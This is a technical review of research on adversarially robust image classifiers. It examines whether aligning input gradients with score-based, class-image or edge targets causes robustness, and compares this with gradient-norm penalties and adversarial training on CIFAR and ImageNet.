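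Adversarial training may be able to do better than 55% on STL. Ganz and colleagues trained for 100 epochs on every dataset, which gave about 15,600 weight updates on STL, a fifth as many as on CIFAR-10. Networks generally need more updates to fit adversarial images than clean ones. But adversarial training also needs a lot of data, so some of its disadvantage on STL is probably real.

The L2 threat model is also much milder on STL. An L2 perturbation of size 0.5, spread evenly over STL's 27,648 pixel values, changes each by about 0.8/255, compared with 2.3/255 on CIFAR-10. This is one reason the networks keep most of their correct answers.

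On CIFAR-100, the score-based network nearly matches L2 adversarial training in all three columns. Both are about 16 to 18 points less accurate on clean images than the standard network. L-infinity adversarial training reaches 14.63% robust accuracy, compared with 8.24% for the score-based network. Ganz and colleagues report no adversarially trained network for Tiny ImageNet. Score-based alignment lowers clean accuracy by only 3.8 points there, but it gives little protection in the L-infinity norm.

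They also tried score-based targets on two kinds of network that have neither ResNet-18's residual convolutional blocks nor a transformer's attention. On CIFAR-10 with L2 perturbations of 0.5, the alignment loss raised the robust accuracy of three depths of VGG, an older convolutional design, from at most 2.50% to between 35.79% and 42.03%. It raised that of MLP-Mixer, which consists mainly of fully connected layers, from 0.50% to 35.97%. Clean accuracy fell by 9 to 12 points on every network. The effect of the alignment loss therefore doesn't depend on a particular architecture, but it is hard to say how good 36% to 42% is without adversarially trained versions of these networks.

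### Adding the loss to adversarial training

Adversarially trained networks already have aligned gradients, and Ganz and colleagues asked whether aligning them further would help. They added the alignment loss to ordinary L2 adversarial training of a ResNet-18, and to TRADES training of a larger WideResNet-34-10 on L-infinity perturbations. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises the difference between a network's predictions on clean and perturbed images.

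| Network on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, L2 | AutoAttack, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, L2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| The same with the alignment loss | 85.54% | 61.73% | 23.52% |
| TRADES, L-infinity | 83.04% | 57.41% | 43.54% |
| The same with the alignment loss | 84.59% | 62.66% | 45.78% |

The gains are larger against the norm each network was not trained on (3.89 and 5.25 points) than against the norm it was trained on (0.91 and 2.24 points). With 10,000 test images, each accuracy is uncertain by about half a point from sampling alone, and Ganz and colleagues report one value per setting, with no spread across training runs. The 0.91-point gain could be noise. The other gains are too large to be sampling error, though differences between training runs might explain some of them.

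The TRADES baseline has the same problem as the earlier ones. The original PGD-trained network of 2018, also a WideResNet-34-10, has 44.04% robust accuracy and 87.14% clean accuracy on RobustBench. The TRADES network with the alignment loss is only 1.7 points more robust than the 2018 network and 2.6 points less accurate on clean images. It is still unclear whether alignment improves a well-tuned adversarially trained network.

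### Does more alignment bring more robustness?

Ganz and colleagues also trained score-based classifiers with several values of $\lambda$. As $\lambda$ rose, the images from the targeted attack looked more like the target classes, and robust accuracy increased. They conclude that alignment and robustness are highly correlated.

The sweep makes it unlikely that the robustness is an accident of one setting, but it does little to show which effect of the loss is responsible, because increasing $\lambda$ strengthens all of them together. If the alignment loss also shortens the gradients or flattens the network around each image, those changes would produce the same curve.

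Ganz and colleagues judged alignment by eye, looking for visible class features in images altered by a targeted attack. This test is not independent of robustness. In a non-robust network, the attack reaches near-certainty for the target class after an invisible change, and making the image resemble that class would then raise the certainty very little. In a robust network, the attack has to make large changes before the prediction moves, so visible class features are partly a sign of robustness. A network that became robust without any alignment loss would probably pass the test too, as adversarially trained and smoothed networks do.

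The cosine between each class gradient and its target, measured on test images, would have been a more direct measure. Ganz and colleagues trained on this quantity but did not report it for their finished networks. Srinivas and colleagues' comparison with a generative model also gives a number that anyone can recompute. For the score-based networks, this comparison would be close to the training objective, so it would need a different generative model from the one that supplied the targets.

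### What else the alignment loss may have changed

The alignment loss depends only on a gradient's direction, but removing noise from a gradient also shortens it. Suppose a class gradient consists of a component of fixed length $s$ along its target and perpendicular noise. Its length is $s/\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle to the target, so raising the cosine from 0.05 to 0.5 makes the gradient ten times shorter. If the logit gap stays the same and the differences between class gradients shrink by the same factor, the first-order distance to the boundary grows tenfold.

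In that case the shorter gradient is how alignment produces robustness, and it would be unfair to call it a confound. But a penalty on gradient length alone, with no target, might reach the same ratio of logit gap to gradient length, and the visible content of the gradient would then contribute nothing. Ganz and colleagues report neither gradient lengths nor logit gaps, and their tables include no network trained with a gradient-norm penalty. Such a network, tuned to the same clean accuracy, would have been the most informative addition to the paper.

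Curvature raises a similar problem. The alignment loss acts only at the training images, yet the networks must have become fairly smooth throughout the ball that AutoAttack searches around each test image. Ganz and colleagues found it surprising that the effect reaches so far beyond the training images. The objective does not reward smoothness directly, but the targets may encourage it, since a network whose gradients exactly matched targets built from one fixed image per class would have flat boundaries between classes.

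The ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10 fit this idea. Using a single arbitrary photograph per class as the target gave 46.63% L2 robustness, about the same as using the class mean and more than using the nearest neighbour. The nearest neighbour changes with each image, so it doesn't pull the network towards a single flat boundary. An arbitrary frog photograph would probably not work this well as a direction for every image in the dataset if the target's perceptual quality were what mattered. The gaps between these networks are only about five points, so this is at most weak evidence. Training with smooth but meaningless targets, such as a fixed random pattern for each class, would test the idea properly.

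A different worry is that the score-based targets contain information the classifier would not otherwise get. A CIFAR-10 label identifies which of ten classes an image belongs to, and the diffusion model adds ten target vectors of 3,072 numbers for each image. The transformer results suggest that this information itself matters, since score-based alignment raised the transformer's clean accuracy by 5.2 points while alignment with class images lowered it slightly. Ganz and colleagues attribute the rise to regularisation, which a flexible network needs on a small dataset. They may be right, but supervision from a well-trained teacher would produce the same result.

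Generative models are known to make classifiers more robust without gradient alignment, by supplying synthetic training images. On RobustBench, the best ResNet-18-sized network trained with synthetic images is 6 points more robust than the best for which none are noted. The comparison between score-based alignment and adversarial training uses a generative model only for score-based alignment. Training the baselines on images from the same diffusion model would have made the comparison fair.

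The diffusion model can't explain all of the robustness, because the class-image targets use only the training set and still gave a ResNet-18 more than 40% L2 robustness. These weaker networks are better evidence about the cause, since they had no teacher model. They show that supervising the direction of gradients at clean images can make a network substantially robust. None of these experiments tested whether that direction has to be one that people find meaningful.

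### Tests of related objectives

Croce and Hein exposed JARN's weakness within a year by retraining it. No outside group seems to have checked the score-based networks in a similar way, but later papers tend to cite the result as settled. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), for example, describes earlier work as connecting robustness and alignment in both directions. The closest independent evidence comes from experiments with different objectives.

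Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) tested Srinivas and Fleuret's conjecture that score matching might work like adversarial training in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with Srinivas and Fleuret's score-matching term, a gradient-norm penalty, or a new penalty of their own, and attacked each network with 20-step PGD.

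| Training on CIFAR-100 | Clean accuracy | L2 size 0.1 | L2 size 0.3 | L2 size 0.5 | L-infinity size 3/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.62% | 37.40% | 11.54% | 4.92% | 4.35% |
| With score matching | 56.66% | 39.78% | 13.88% | 5.29% | 4.85% |
| With gradient-norm penalty | 57.94% | 40.94% | 14.88% | 5.70% | 5.16% |
| With density penalty | 58.62% | 47.03% | 26.76% | 15.19% | 13.38% |

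In Yang and colleagues' experiments, score matching added less than half a point of robust accuracy at an L2 perturbation size of 0.5, whereas Ganz and colleagues measured 29.25% with score-based targets on the same dataset and threat model. The training conditions differ, as Yang and colleagues' standard network is almost 16 points less accurate than Ganz and colleagues'. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues report 15.47% under AutoAttack for score matching, but they don't give the perturbation size or a standard network's result for comparison.

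Score matching pulls every class gradient towards much the same vector, and a component shared by all classes doesn't affect the predicted label. Ganz and colleagues' score-based targets keep only what distinguishes the classes, so the weak result for score matching doesn't refute theirs. It does show that making a classifier's gradients resemble a score isn't enough for robustness, and that any benefit has to come from the differences between classes.

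Yang and colleagues' own method points in another direction. It penalises the length of

$$\nabla_x \log \sum_i e^{f_i(x)} = \sum_i p_i(x) \nabla f_i(x),$$

the gradient of the log-density that the network implicitly assigns to the image. Score matching would have this vector resemble the score of real images, while the penalty pushes it towards zero. The penalty gave about three times as much robustness at an L2 size of 0.5. In principle, a network could satisfy it without becoming any more robust, by subtracting $\log \sum_j e^{f_j(x)}$ from every logit, which sets the vector to zero and changes no prediction. The trained networks evidently did something more useful. Their gain fits the view that flatness brings robustness even when nothing steers the gradient towards a meaningful target, though Yang and colleagues tested the CIFAR-100 networks only with PGD.

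Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, supervised gradients for a different purpose, to study model inversion. In this attack, someone uses a classifier to reconstruct typical members of a class, such as a person's face, from the classifier's private training data. Their training term rewards gradients that lie along the image manifold, which they estimate with the image decoder from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. The alignment score is the cosine of the angle between a gradient and the estimated manifold, and a random vector would score about 0.14.

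Fine-tuning a face-recognition network with this term raised its alignment score from 0.175 to 0.406, and its gradients showed progressively clearer facial structure. Test accuracy fell from 96.53% to 91.80%. The attack's success rate rose from 77.92% to 80.76% at an intermediate alignment score of 0.339, then dropped to 69.72% for the most aligned network. Peng and colleagues tested resistance to inversion, so their results don't show whether the aligned networks also resist adversarial perturbations. The results confirm that training for alignment lowers clean accuracy on other kinds of images, and they suggest that moderate alignment weakens privacy.

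To save computation, Peng and colleagues aligned the sum of all the class gradients instead of each gradient separately. The sum can lie along the manifold even when the individual gradients do not. For example, if the first coordinate runs along the manifold, the gradients $(1, 10)$ and $(1, -10)$ are both almost perpendicular to it, but their sum, $(2, 0)$, lies along it. The difference between them, which decides the label, is $(0, 20)$ and is perpendicular to the manifold. A test of adversarial robustness with this objective would therefore provide little evidence about alignment unless the individual gradients had improved too.

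Most other successors have returned to adversarial training, either using generative models to assist it or using the aligned gradients it produces to generate images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) aligns a classifier's internal representations of adversarial images with those of a frozen diffusion model, but does not supervise the input gradients. Ganz and Elad themselves used adversarial training in CLIPAG, which *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) describes as an extension of aligned gradients to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Neither approach tests whether alignment causes robustness, since both train on adversarial images. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) returns to that question on ImageNet, without a generative model, by aligning class gradients with the edges in each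 image.

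## Aligning gradients with image edges on ImageNet

In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) computed each gradient's target from the image itself, so they needed neither a generative model nor representative images. They worked on full ImageNet, mainly with a Swin transformer, a vision transformer that applies attention within small windows and shifts the windows between layers. They attacked the models with L-infinity perturbations of up to 4/255, the usual limit for ImageNet.

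### Where the gradients are large

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured edges with Sobel filters, which estimate how fast pixel values change horizontally and vertically at each point. They added the squares of the two estimates to get a map of edge energy. Squaring makes strong edges dominate the map. For example, a brightness step from 0.2 to 0.8 gives 0.36, which is 144 times the 0.0025 from a faint step between 0.50 and 0.55.

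They compared this map with the saliency map, which records the largest absolute value of the class gradient across the three colour channels at each pixel. For each of 10,000 validation images, they computed the correlation between the logarithms of the two maps. The average was -0.45 for a standard Swin transformer and +0.56 for two robust ones, one trained adversarially and the other trained on clean images with a gradient-norm penalty.

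The standard network's class gradient tends to be largest in flat regions of the image, and a robust network's tends to be largest at edges. The correlation between edge energy and log saliency has a standard deviation of about 0.15 across images, so the difference between the two kinds of network is large by comparison. However, a correlation of 0.56 means that edge energy accounts for only about a third of the variation in log saliency. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues believe this understates the relationship, because the filters also pick up the edges of irrelevant objects.

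The saliency map is unsigned, so it shows where a classifier is sensitive but not which change would raise a class's score. A positive correlation is therefore a weaker property than perceptual alignment in the sense where following the gradient adds visible features of a class.

### The edge objective

To find out whether this pattern is merely a consequence of robustness, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a network to have it. Their regulariser is

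$$\mathcal{L}_{edge}(x) = \mathcal{L}_{\cos}\big(\nabla f_t(x),\; |g_u * x|^2 + |g_v * x|^2\big), \qquad t \sim \mathrm{softmax}\big(f(x)/0.5\big).$$

Here $g_u$ and $g_v$ are horizontal and vertical derivative-of-Gaussian filters, used instead of the Sobel filters, and $*$ is convolution. The loss $\mathcal{L}_{\cos}$ decreases as the cosine between its two arguments increases.

For each image, the edge objective samples one class, $t$, from the network's predictions over ImageNet's thousand classes and aligns only that class's gradient, whereas Ganz and colleagues aligned every class gradient on CIFAR-10. It divides the logits by 0.5 before sampling, which squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, favouring the likely classes. If the network gives two classes 60% and 40%, the objective samples them 69% and 31% of the time. At 90% and 10%, it samples the likelier class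 almost 99% of the time. The objective therefore mostly supervises the predicted class's gradient. The runner-up's gradient matters just as much for the distance to the decision boundary, but the objective supervises it less as the network becomes more confident.

They started from a public base-size Swin transformer that had already had standard training on ImageNet, and trained it for another 128 epochs. Adversarial training and the gradient-norm penalty took 100 epochs, also starting from a pretrained network.

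| Training of the Swin transformer | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 4/255 | Correlation of saliency with edges | Correlation of loss gradient with edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.19% | 0.00% | -0.45 | -0.44 |
| Edge alignment | 76.80% | 35.02% | +0.61 | +0.39 |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 77.78% | 51.58% | +0.56 | +0.57 |
| Adversarial training, three PGD steps | 77.20% | 56.12% | +0.56 | +0.57 |

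Edge alignment took the network from no robustness to 62% of the robust accuracy that adversarial training achieved. The edge-aligned and adversarially trained networks have almost the same clean accuracy, so that explains very little of the 21-point gap in robust accuracy. Under attack, the edge-aligned network still correctly classifies 46% of the images it gets right without an attack, compared with 73% for the adversarially trained network.

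Gradient masking probably doesn't account for all of the 35%, because AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also ran longer attacks, larger perturbations and transfer attacks, but only on the gradient-norm network. They tested the edge-aligned transformer at one perturbation size in one norm, as far as they report.

They contrast their result with the small gains that Ganz and colleagues got on Tiny ImageNet. But Ganz and colleagues used a much smaller convolutional network, so the comparison doesn't show that edges are a better target than class images or diffusion models.

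Unlike the targets in those experiments, the edge target can't carry over robustness from a teacher or information from a generative model, because two fixed filters produce it. The pretrained network isn't a source of robustness either, as standard Swin transformers score 0% under AutoAttack.

### Two variants that failed

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues first tried to align the loss gradient with the image edges, then the saliency map, and finally settled on the class gradient. They illustrate all three versions with a ResNet-50 that uses GeLU, a smooth alternative to ReLU. The attack is only ten steps of PGD.

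| Training of the ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | Cosine with the edge target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.05% | 1.04% | not given |
| Loss gradient aligned | 74.21% | 1.21% | 0.00 |
| Saliency map aligned | 74.43% | 2.80% | 0.96 |
| Class gradient aligned | 57.51% | 25.46% | 0.74 |
| Adversarial training | 59.38% | 38.22% | not given |

The optimisation failed to align the loss gradient with image edges. After more than 27 epochs, the cosine similarity between them was still 0.00, and the gradients looked as noisy as the standard network's.

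Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues don't explain why, but the objective may conflict with classification. The loss gradient points in the direction that makes the correct label less likely, so aligning it with the edge map trains the network to become less confident in the correct label whenever the edges get brighter, whatever the image shows. Their training recipe also uses label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability to the wrong classes. A network that matches the smoothed labels exactly has a loss gradient of zero, so there is no direction to align.

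Training did converge when it aligned the saliency map, and it reached a far higher cosine similarity than the version that worked. But the saliency map takes the absolute value of the gradient, so the gradient's sign was unconstrained, and the network learned a shortcut in which the sign flips between nearby pixels. The saliency map resembled the image's edges, yet the network was barely more robust than a standard one.

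A small example suggests why the flipping matters. Four neighbouring pixels that cross an edge have values 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, and the gradient there could be $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ or $(1, -1, 1, -1)$. Both gradients give the same saliency map, and an attack that changes each pixel by $\epsilon$ can move the score by $4\epsilon$ in either case. But the inner product with the image is 2.0 for the first gradient and 0 for the second. In a nearly linear network with small bias terms, the flipping gradient is just as exposed to attack but contributes nothing to the score of the natural image. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so most sign-flipping patterns will have this problem.

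The saliency variant's gradient highlights what a person would expect, but the network has almost no robustness. This variant also serves as a control for the class-gradient version. Both failed variants kept their clean accuracy but gained almost no accuracy under attack, so extra training with heavy data augmentation doesn't produce robustness by itself.

### A target that is the same for every class

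The edge map depends only on the image, so the gradients for all classes have the same target. Adding the same function of the image to every logit could therefore satisfy the alignment loss without changing any prediction.

The shift would not have to be large. If a class gradient is at right angles to the edge map, adding a vector along the map that is 1.1 times as long as the gradient gives a cosine of 0.74 with the map, the value the ResNet-50 reached.

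Adversarial training doesn't determine the class gradients either. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) claims that robust classifiers' gradients resist arbitrary manipulation because the attacks used in training depend on those gradients. But the attacks normally follow the loss gradient, which the shift doesn't affect.

The edge-aligned network became robust, so it can't have relied on a shift alone. The loss gradient is further evidence. The objective doesn't include this gradient and a shift can't change it, yet its correlation with the edges rose from -0.44 to +0.39. The saliency map's correlation is still much higher, at +0.61, whereas the two correlations are nearly equal in the other robust networks. Part of the alignment in the class gradients may therefore come from a component that all classes share, which doesn't affect the predicted label.

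The robustness may come partly from shorter gradients, since removing the part of a gradient perpendicular to its target shortens it. Ganz and colleagues' alignment loss may have had the same side effect. With edge maps, all classes share one target, so removing that part would also shrink the differences between class gradients. The edge map would then serve mainly as a fixed reference direction, and its resemblance to the image might matter very little.

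The robustness may also come from concentration. Edge energy is near zero over most of a typical photograph, so a gradient aligned with it must concentrate on fewer pixels, which helps against L-infinity attacks in particular. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) reports that sparse gradients and robustness also appear together in two-layer networks trained on two CIFAR classes. Adversarial training raised a sparsity score from about 0.12 to 0.20, and a penalty on total variation, a measure of how much a function changes overall, raised it to 0.22. Both made the networks more robust. An L2 attack on the edge-aligned Swin transformer would help show how much of its robustness depends on concentration.

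To test both explanations, a control experiment could use the edge map of a different photograph for each image. This map would be equally smooth and sparse but unrelated to the image. If the network were just as robust, the match between gradient and image could not be the cause of its robustness.

### Whether perceptual similarity is the cause

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues regard the result as significant evidence that "perceptual similarity directly causes robustness". They argue that the edge objective regularises only the gradient's direction and does not directly constrain its length, and they describe the finding as independent of the norm.

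That is true of the objective, but the paper doesn't show that it is true of the trained network. It reports gradient norms for several other networks but not for the edge-aligned one. The L1 norm of the loss gradient averages 3,892 for a standard Swin transformer of the same size and 37 for an adversarially trained one. The project page covers only the gradient-norm penalty. *Adversarial robustness without perturbations* (Rodríguez Muñoz, 2024), an MIT thesis on the same work, is worded more carefully. Its abstract claims robustness only "without explicit regularization of the norm".

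The edge-aligned network's gradients almost certainly became much smaller relative to its logit gaps, at least on the images it still classified correctly under AutoAttack. Otherwise, a step of 4/255 in every pixel value would normally change the label. Nobody has reported whether alignment did anything beyond this reduction. The gradient-norm network reached 51.58% with no edge target, and its gradients lined up with the edges anyway.

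The right comparison would be with a gradient-norm network that has the same ratio of gradient length to logit gap. If the edge-aligned network were more robust, the direction of its gradient would have contributed to its robustness separately from the gradient's length. If the two were equally robust, edge alignment would be an indirect and less effective way of shrinking the gradient. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues say they have released their models and code, so the comparison might require only measurements if the edge-aligned network is among them.

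The correlations in their table of Swin transformers don't favour the direct causal reading either. The edge-aligned network has the highest correlation between saliency and edges but is the least robust of the three non-standard networks. The loss-gradient correlations do follow the order of robustness, although the two most robust networks are nearly tied. This would be expected if robustness depended on the differences between class gradients, but four networks are too few to establish a trend.

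The term "perceptual similarity" also overstates what the target captures. Edge energy is never negative, so if the gradient for "dog" matched it perfectly, brightening every edge in the picture, including those of the fence behind the dog, would raise the "dog" score. The same would be true for "cat". A person would recognise the gradient as an outline of the image, but following it wouldn't turn anything into a dog or a cat. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues didn't report generating images with the network, so it is unknown whether its gradients are perceptually aligned in the stronger sense that following them produces recognisable features of the class.

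### From edge gradients to edge-based networks

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that the result may be most useful for designing networks. An architecture that focuses on edges by construction is easier to imagine than one that has small gradients by construction, and the edge-focused one might be robust after ordinary training. They left this to future work.

*The Shape of Events* (Kihara, Yasuki and Taki, 2026) gives a rough indication of how far reliance on edges goes, though the experiment changed what the network learned from, not its architecture. A ResNet-34 trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs also learned to match the predictions of a network trained on recordings of the same images from an event camera, a sensor that registers only changes in brightness and therefore captures mostly contours. This network relied more on shape and less on colour and fine texture than a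 baseline ResNet-34, and its clean accuracy was 69.7%, compared with 73.9% for the baseline.

The event-trained student was more accurate than the baseline under PGD for perturbations up to 1/255, a quarter of the size in the Swin experiments. Kihara and colleagues didn't test larger perturbations or run AutoAttack, and they limit their claim accordingly. The student was also more fragile than the baseline in some respects, and kept less of its accuracy on heavily pixelated images, where contours are broken up. A network that relies on edges can still be attacked, because an L-infinity perturbation of 4/255 can change the difference between two neighbouring pixels by 8/255, enough to add or erase a faint edge.

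## Penalising the size of input gradients

In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, a plain penalty on gradient length made a Swin transformer far more robust than edge alignment did. The penalty doesn't specify what a gradient should look like, yet the penalised network's gradients lined up with image edges as closely as those of an adversarially trained network. The method is therefore a useful test of whether alignment produces robustness or the reverse, provided the robustness is real, which researchers had good reason to doubt for years.

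### Double backpropagation

A gradient-norm penalty adds the size of the loss gradient to the usual training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(f(x), y) + \lambda \, \|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x), y)\|.$$

Some versions square the norm, and others penalise the class gradients instead of the loss gradient. Training requires working out how each weight affects the penalty. The program runs the image through the network and backpropagates the loss to the pixels to get the input gradient. It then computes the gradient's norm and backpropagates a second time, through the whole calculation that produced the gradient, to reach the weights. This takes five passes through the network per batch, compared with two in standard training.

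Drucker and Le Cun (1991), in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, called the procedure double backpropagation. They wanted a character recogniser whose output changed little when its input changed slightly, and they reported that such a network did better on new characters. Their aim was unrelated to adversarial attacks.

The connection with attacks comes from the first-order approximation of the loss. Within a ball of radius $\epsilon$, an attacker can raise the loss by about $\epsilon$ times the dual norm of its gradient:

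$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(x + \delta) \approx \mathcal{L}(x) + \epsilon \, \|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x)\|_q.$$

Adversarial training minimises the left side, and a gradient-norm penalty minimises the right side. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) showed in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that training on equal parts clean and adversarial images is, to first order, the same as penalising the dual norm of the input gradient with weight $\epsilon/2$. One-step L-infinity attacks correspond to an L1 penalty, and L2 attacks to an L2 penalty.

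A penalised network never trains on perturbed images, but for small perturbations the penalty has the same effect as adversarial training. It therefore can't cleanly test whether alignment causes robustness, so Ganz and colleagues left it out of their test. It can still show whether alignment appears when the training loss has no term for it.

A network can also reduce the penalty by becoming overconfident. This shrinks the loss gradient, and so masks it, without moving the decision boundary. Finlay and Oberman point out that several defences based on small gradients turned out to work this way, which made researchers sceptical of the whole approach.

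### Early results and the attacks behind them

In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) tested double backpropagation as a defence. They penalised the squared L2 norm of the loss gradient with respect to the input in small convolutional networks for MNIST, SVHN and notMNIST, a dataset of letters in varied typefaces. These networks held up well against adversarial examples computed on other networks, and at large perturbation sizes they did better than networks trained on one-step attacks. Ross and Doshi-Velez concluded that the penalty increased robustness at least as much as adversarial training.

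Ross and Doshi-Velez's attacks were too weak to support that conclusion. Their accuracy figures come from one-step attacks, and they acknowledge that the penalised networks seemed vulnerable when the attack used the network's own gradients. They also ran iterated attacks but didn't report accuracy for them, because the resulting images often looked more like the target class than the original one. They did rule out one form of gradient masking. The penalised networks kept small but non-zero probabilities on the wrong classes, whereas under defensive distillation, a rival defence, those probabilities vanished along with the loss gradients.

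Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, penalised all the class gradients together. The Jacobian $J(x)$ is the matrix whose rows are the class gradients, and its Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. They showed that the first-order L2 distance to the decision boundary is at least

$$\frac{\min_{j \neq c} |f_c(x) - f_j(x)|}{\sqrt{2} \, \|J(x)\|_F},$$

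so the bound improves if training shrinks the Jacobian and keeps the logit gap. They took networks that had finished standard training and continued training them with the penalty. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose slightly, from 88.79% to 89.16%. The average perturbation that DeepFool needed grew from 1.21% to 3.42% of the image's L2 length. Adversarial training reached only 1.23%, but this was again the one-step version.

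Jakubovitz and Giryes used a one-step attack, an attack that changes one pixel at a time, and DeepFool, which can overstate the distance to the boundary. In their MNIST results, the average Jacobian norm fell by a factor of 4.4, but the DeepFool distance grew by a factor of only 1.7. Smaller logit gaps could explain the difference. So could the removal of a component that all the class gradients share, which shrinks the Jacobian without moving the boundary.

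They also tried penalising only the differences between class gradients, which are the quantities in the distance formula. On CIFAR-10 this raised the DeepFool distance to just 2.08% of the image's length. In theory this penalty is better targeted, so its weaker result may reflect the strength they chose.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues wanted mainly to explain vulnerability, not to build a defence. They trained small CIFAR-10 networks with L1 gradient penalties, L2 gradient penalties, one-step attacks or seven-step PGD, each at several strengths. All these methods gave nearly the same trade-off between clean accuracy and vulnerability. The average length of the loss gradient predicted a network's vulnerability almost perfectly, whichever training method was used. But the attack allowed perturbations of only 0.5% of the pixel range, about 1.3/255. That is a sixth of the usual CIFAR-10 limit,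 and the linear approximation should be most accurate for such small perturbations.

They also found that gradients are much longer on test images than on training images, and that the gap widens during training. Penalising gradients on training images therefore only partly controls them on new images. The same problem could affect an alignment loss, which is also applied only to training images.

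### Finite differences

Finlay and Oberman replaced double backpropagation with a cheaper approximation. They compute the loss gradient, scale it to a unit vector $d$, and measure how much the loss rises after a small step $h$ in that direction:

$$\|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x)\|_2^2 \approx \left( \frac{\mathcal{L}(x + hd) - \mathcal{L}(x)}{h} \right)^2.$$

The program treats $d$ as a constant, so it needs only ordinary backpropagation to update the weights. The penalty also usefully discourages curvature, because the estimate grows if the loss curves upwards between $x$ and $x + hd$.

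They trained a 34-layer ResNeXt, a variant of ResNet, on CIFAR-10 and attacked 1,000 test images with four methods, including one that uses no gradients. For each image they kept the smallest successful perturbation. The table gives their L-infinity results as accuracies.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Under attack, 2/255 | Under attack, 8/255 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.64% | 29.18% | 1.06% | 2.1 hours |
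| Squared L1 penalty, weak | 93.55% | 75.08% | 29.59% | 5.2 hours |
| Squared L1 penalty, strong | 90.98% | 81.53% | 41.31% | 5.2 hours |
| Adversarial training, 2/255 | 93.83% | 83.20% | 46.10% | 10.8 hours |
| Adversarial training, 8/255 | 83.67% | 77.14% | 53.98% | 12.1 hours |

Finlay and Oberman describe the penalty as competitive with adversarial training. In this table, though, the network adversarially trained at 2/255 beats both penalised networks in every column except training time. The attacks may also have been too weak. Finlay and Oberman's network adversarially trained at 8/255 scores 53.98%, whereas the larger network from the original PGD paper scores 44.04% on RobustBench.

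Masking can't explain some of their evidence. They applied randomized smoothing to an L2-penalised network and certified 37% of CIFAR-10 test images against every perturbation up to an L2 size of 0.5. The figure was 8% for the standard network and 43% for a network trained specifically for smoothing in an earlier paper.

On ImageNet, Finlay and Oberman trained a ResNet-50 with the penalty in about 34 hours on four consumer graphics cards, compared with 20 hours for standard training. They report top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses. The penalty raised this accuracy from 9.79% to 47.21% under perturbations of 2/255, but at 8/255 accuracy with the penalty was 4.07%. They didn't adversarially train an ImageNet network for comparison because it would have taken too long.

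### The result on ImageNet

By 2024 the general view was that gradient-norm penalties were much weaker than adversarial training on large datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues revisited the question with a base-size Swin transformer. They penalised the L1 norm of the loss gradient, the dual of the L-infinity norm they attacked with:

$$0.8 \, \mathcal{L}(f(x), y) + 1.2 \, \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma} \, \|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x), y)\|_1.$$

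Here $\epsilon$ is 4/255, and $\sigma = 0.225$ accounts for the rescaling of pixel values before they enter the network. Dividing the formula by 0.8 gives the first-order estimate of the loss under an attack 1.5 times the size of $\epsilon$, or 6/255. The adversarially trained network in the comparison was trained with three PGD steps at 4/255.

| Training of the Swin transformer | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 | Time per batch |
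|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.75 s |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 s |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 s |

The penalty achieved 92% of adversarial training's robust accuracy at 4/255 in 63% of the computing time, with slightly higher clean accuracy. The two methods have nearly equal robust accuracy at 1/255, and the gap widens as the perturbation grows, as expected if the penalty is a linear approximation to adversarial training. Under 100-step PGD, the gap stayed below 10 points at every size up to 32/255. A stronger penalty raised robust accuracy at 4/255 to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

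### Smooth activations

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the earlier failures mainly to ReLU, the activation function in most convolutional networks. The Swin transformer uses GeLU, a smooth alternative. To test this, they took a pretrained ResNet-50 and made copies that replaced every ReLU with GeLU or SiLU, another smooth function. The swap reduced clean accuracy to 0%, so they fine-tuned each copy for three epochs. They then trained every version for 50 epochs with each method.

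| Activation in the ResNet-50 | Penalty: clean accuracy | Penalty: AutoAttack, 4/255 | Adversarial training: clean accuracy | Adversarial training: AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GeLU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

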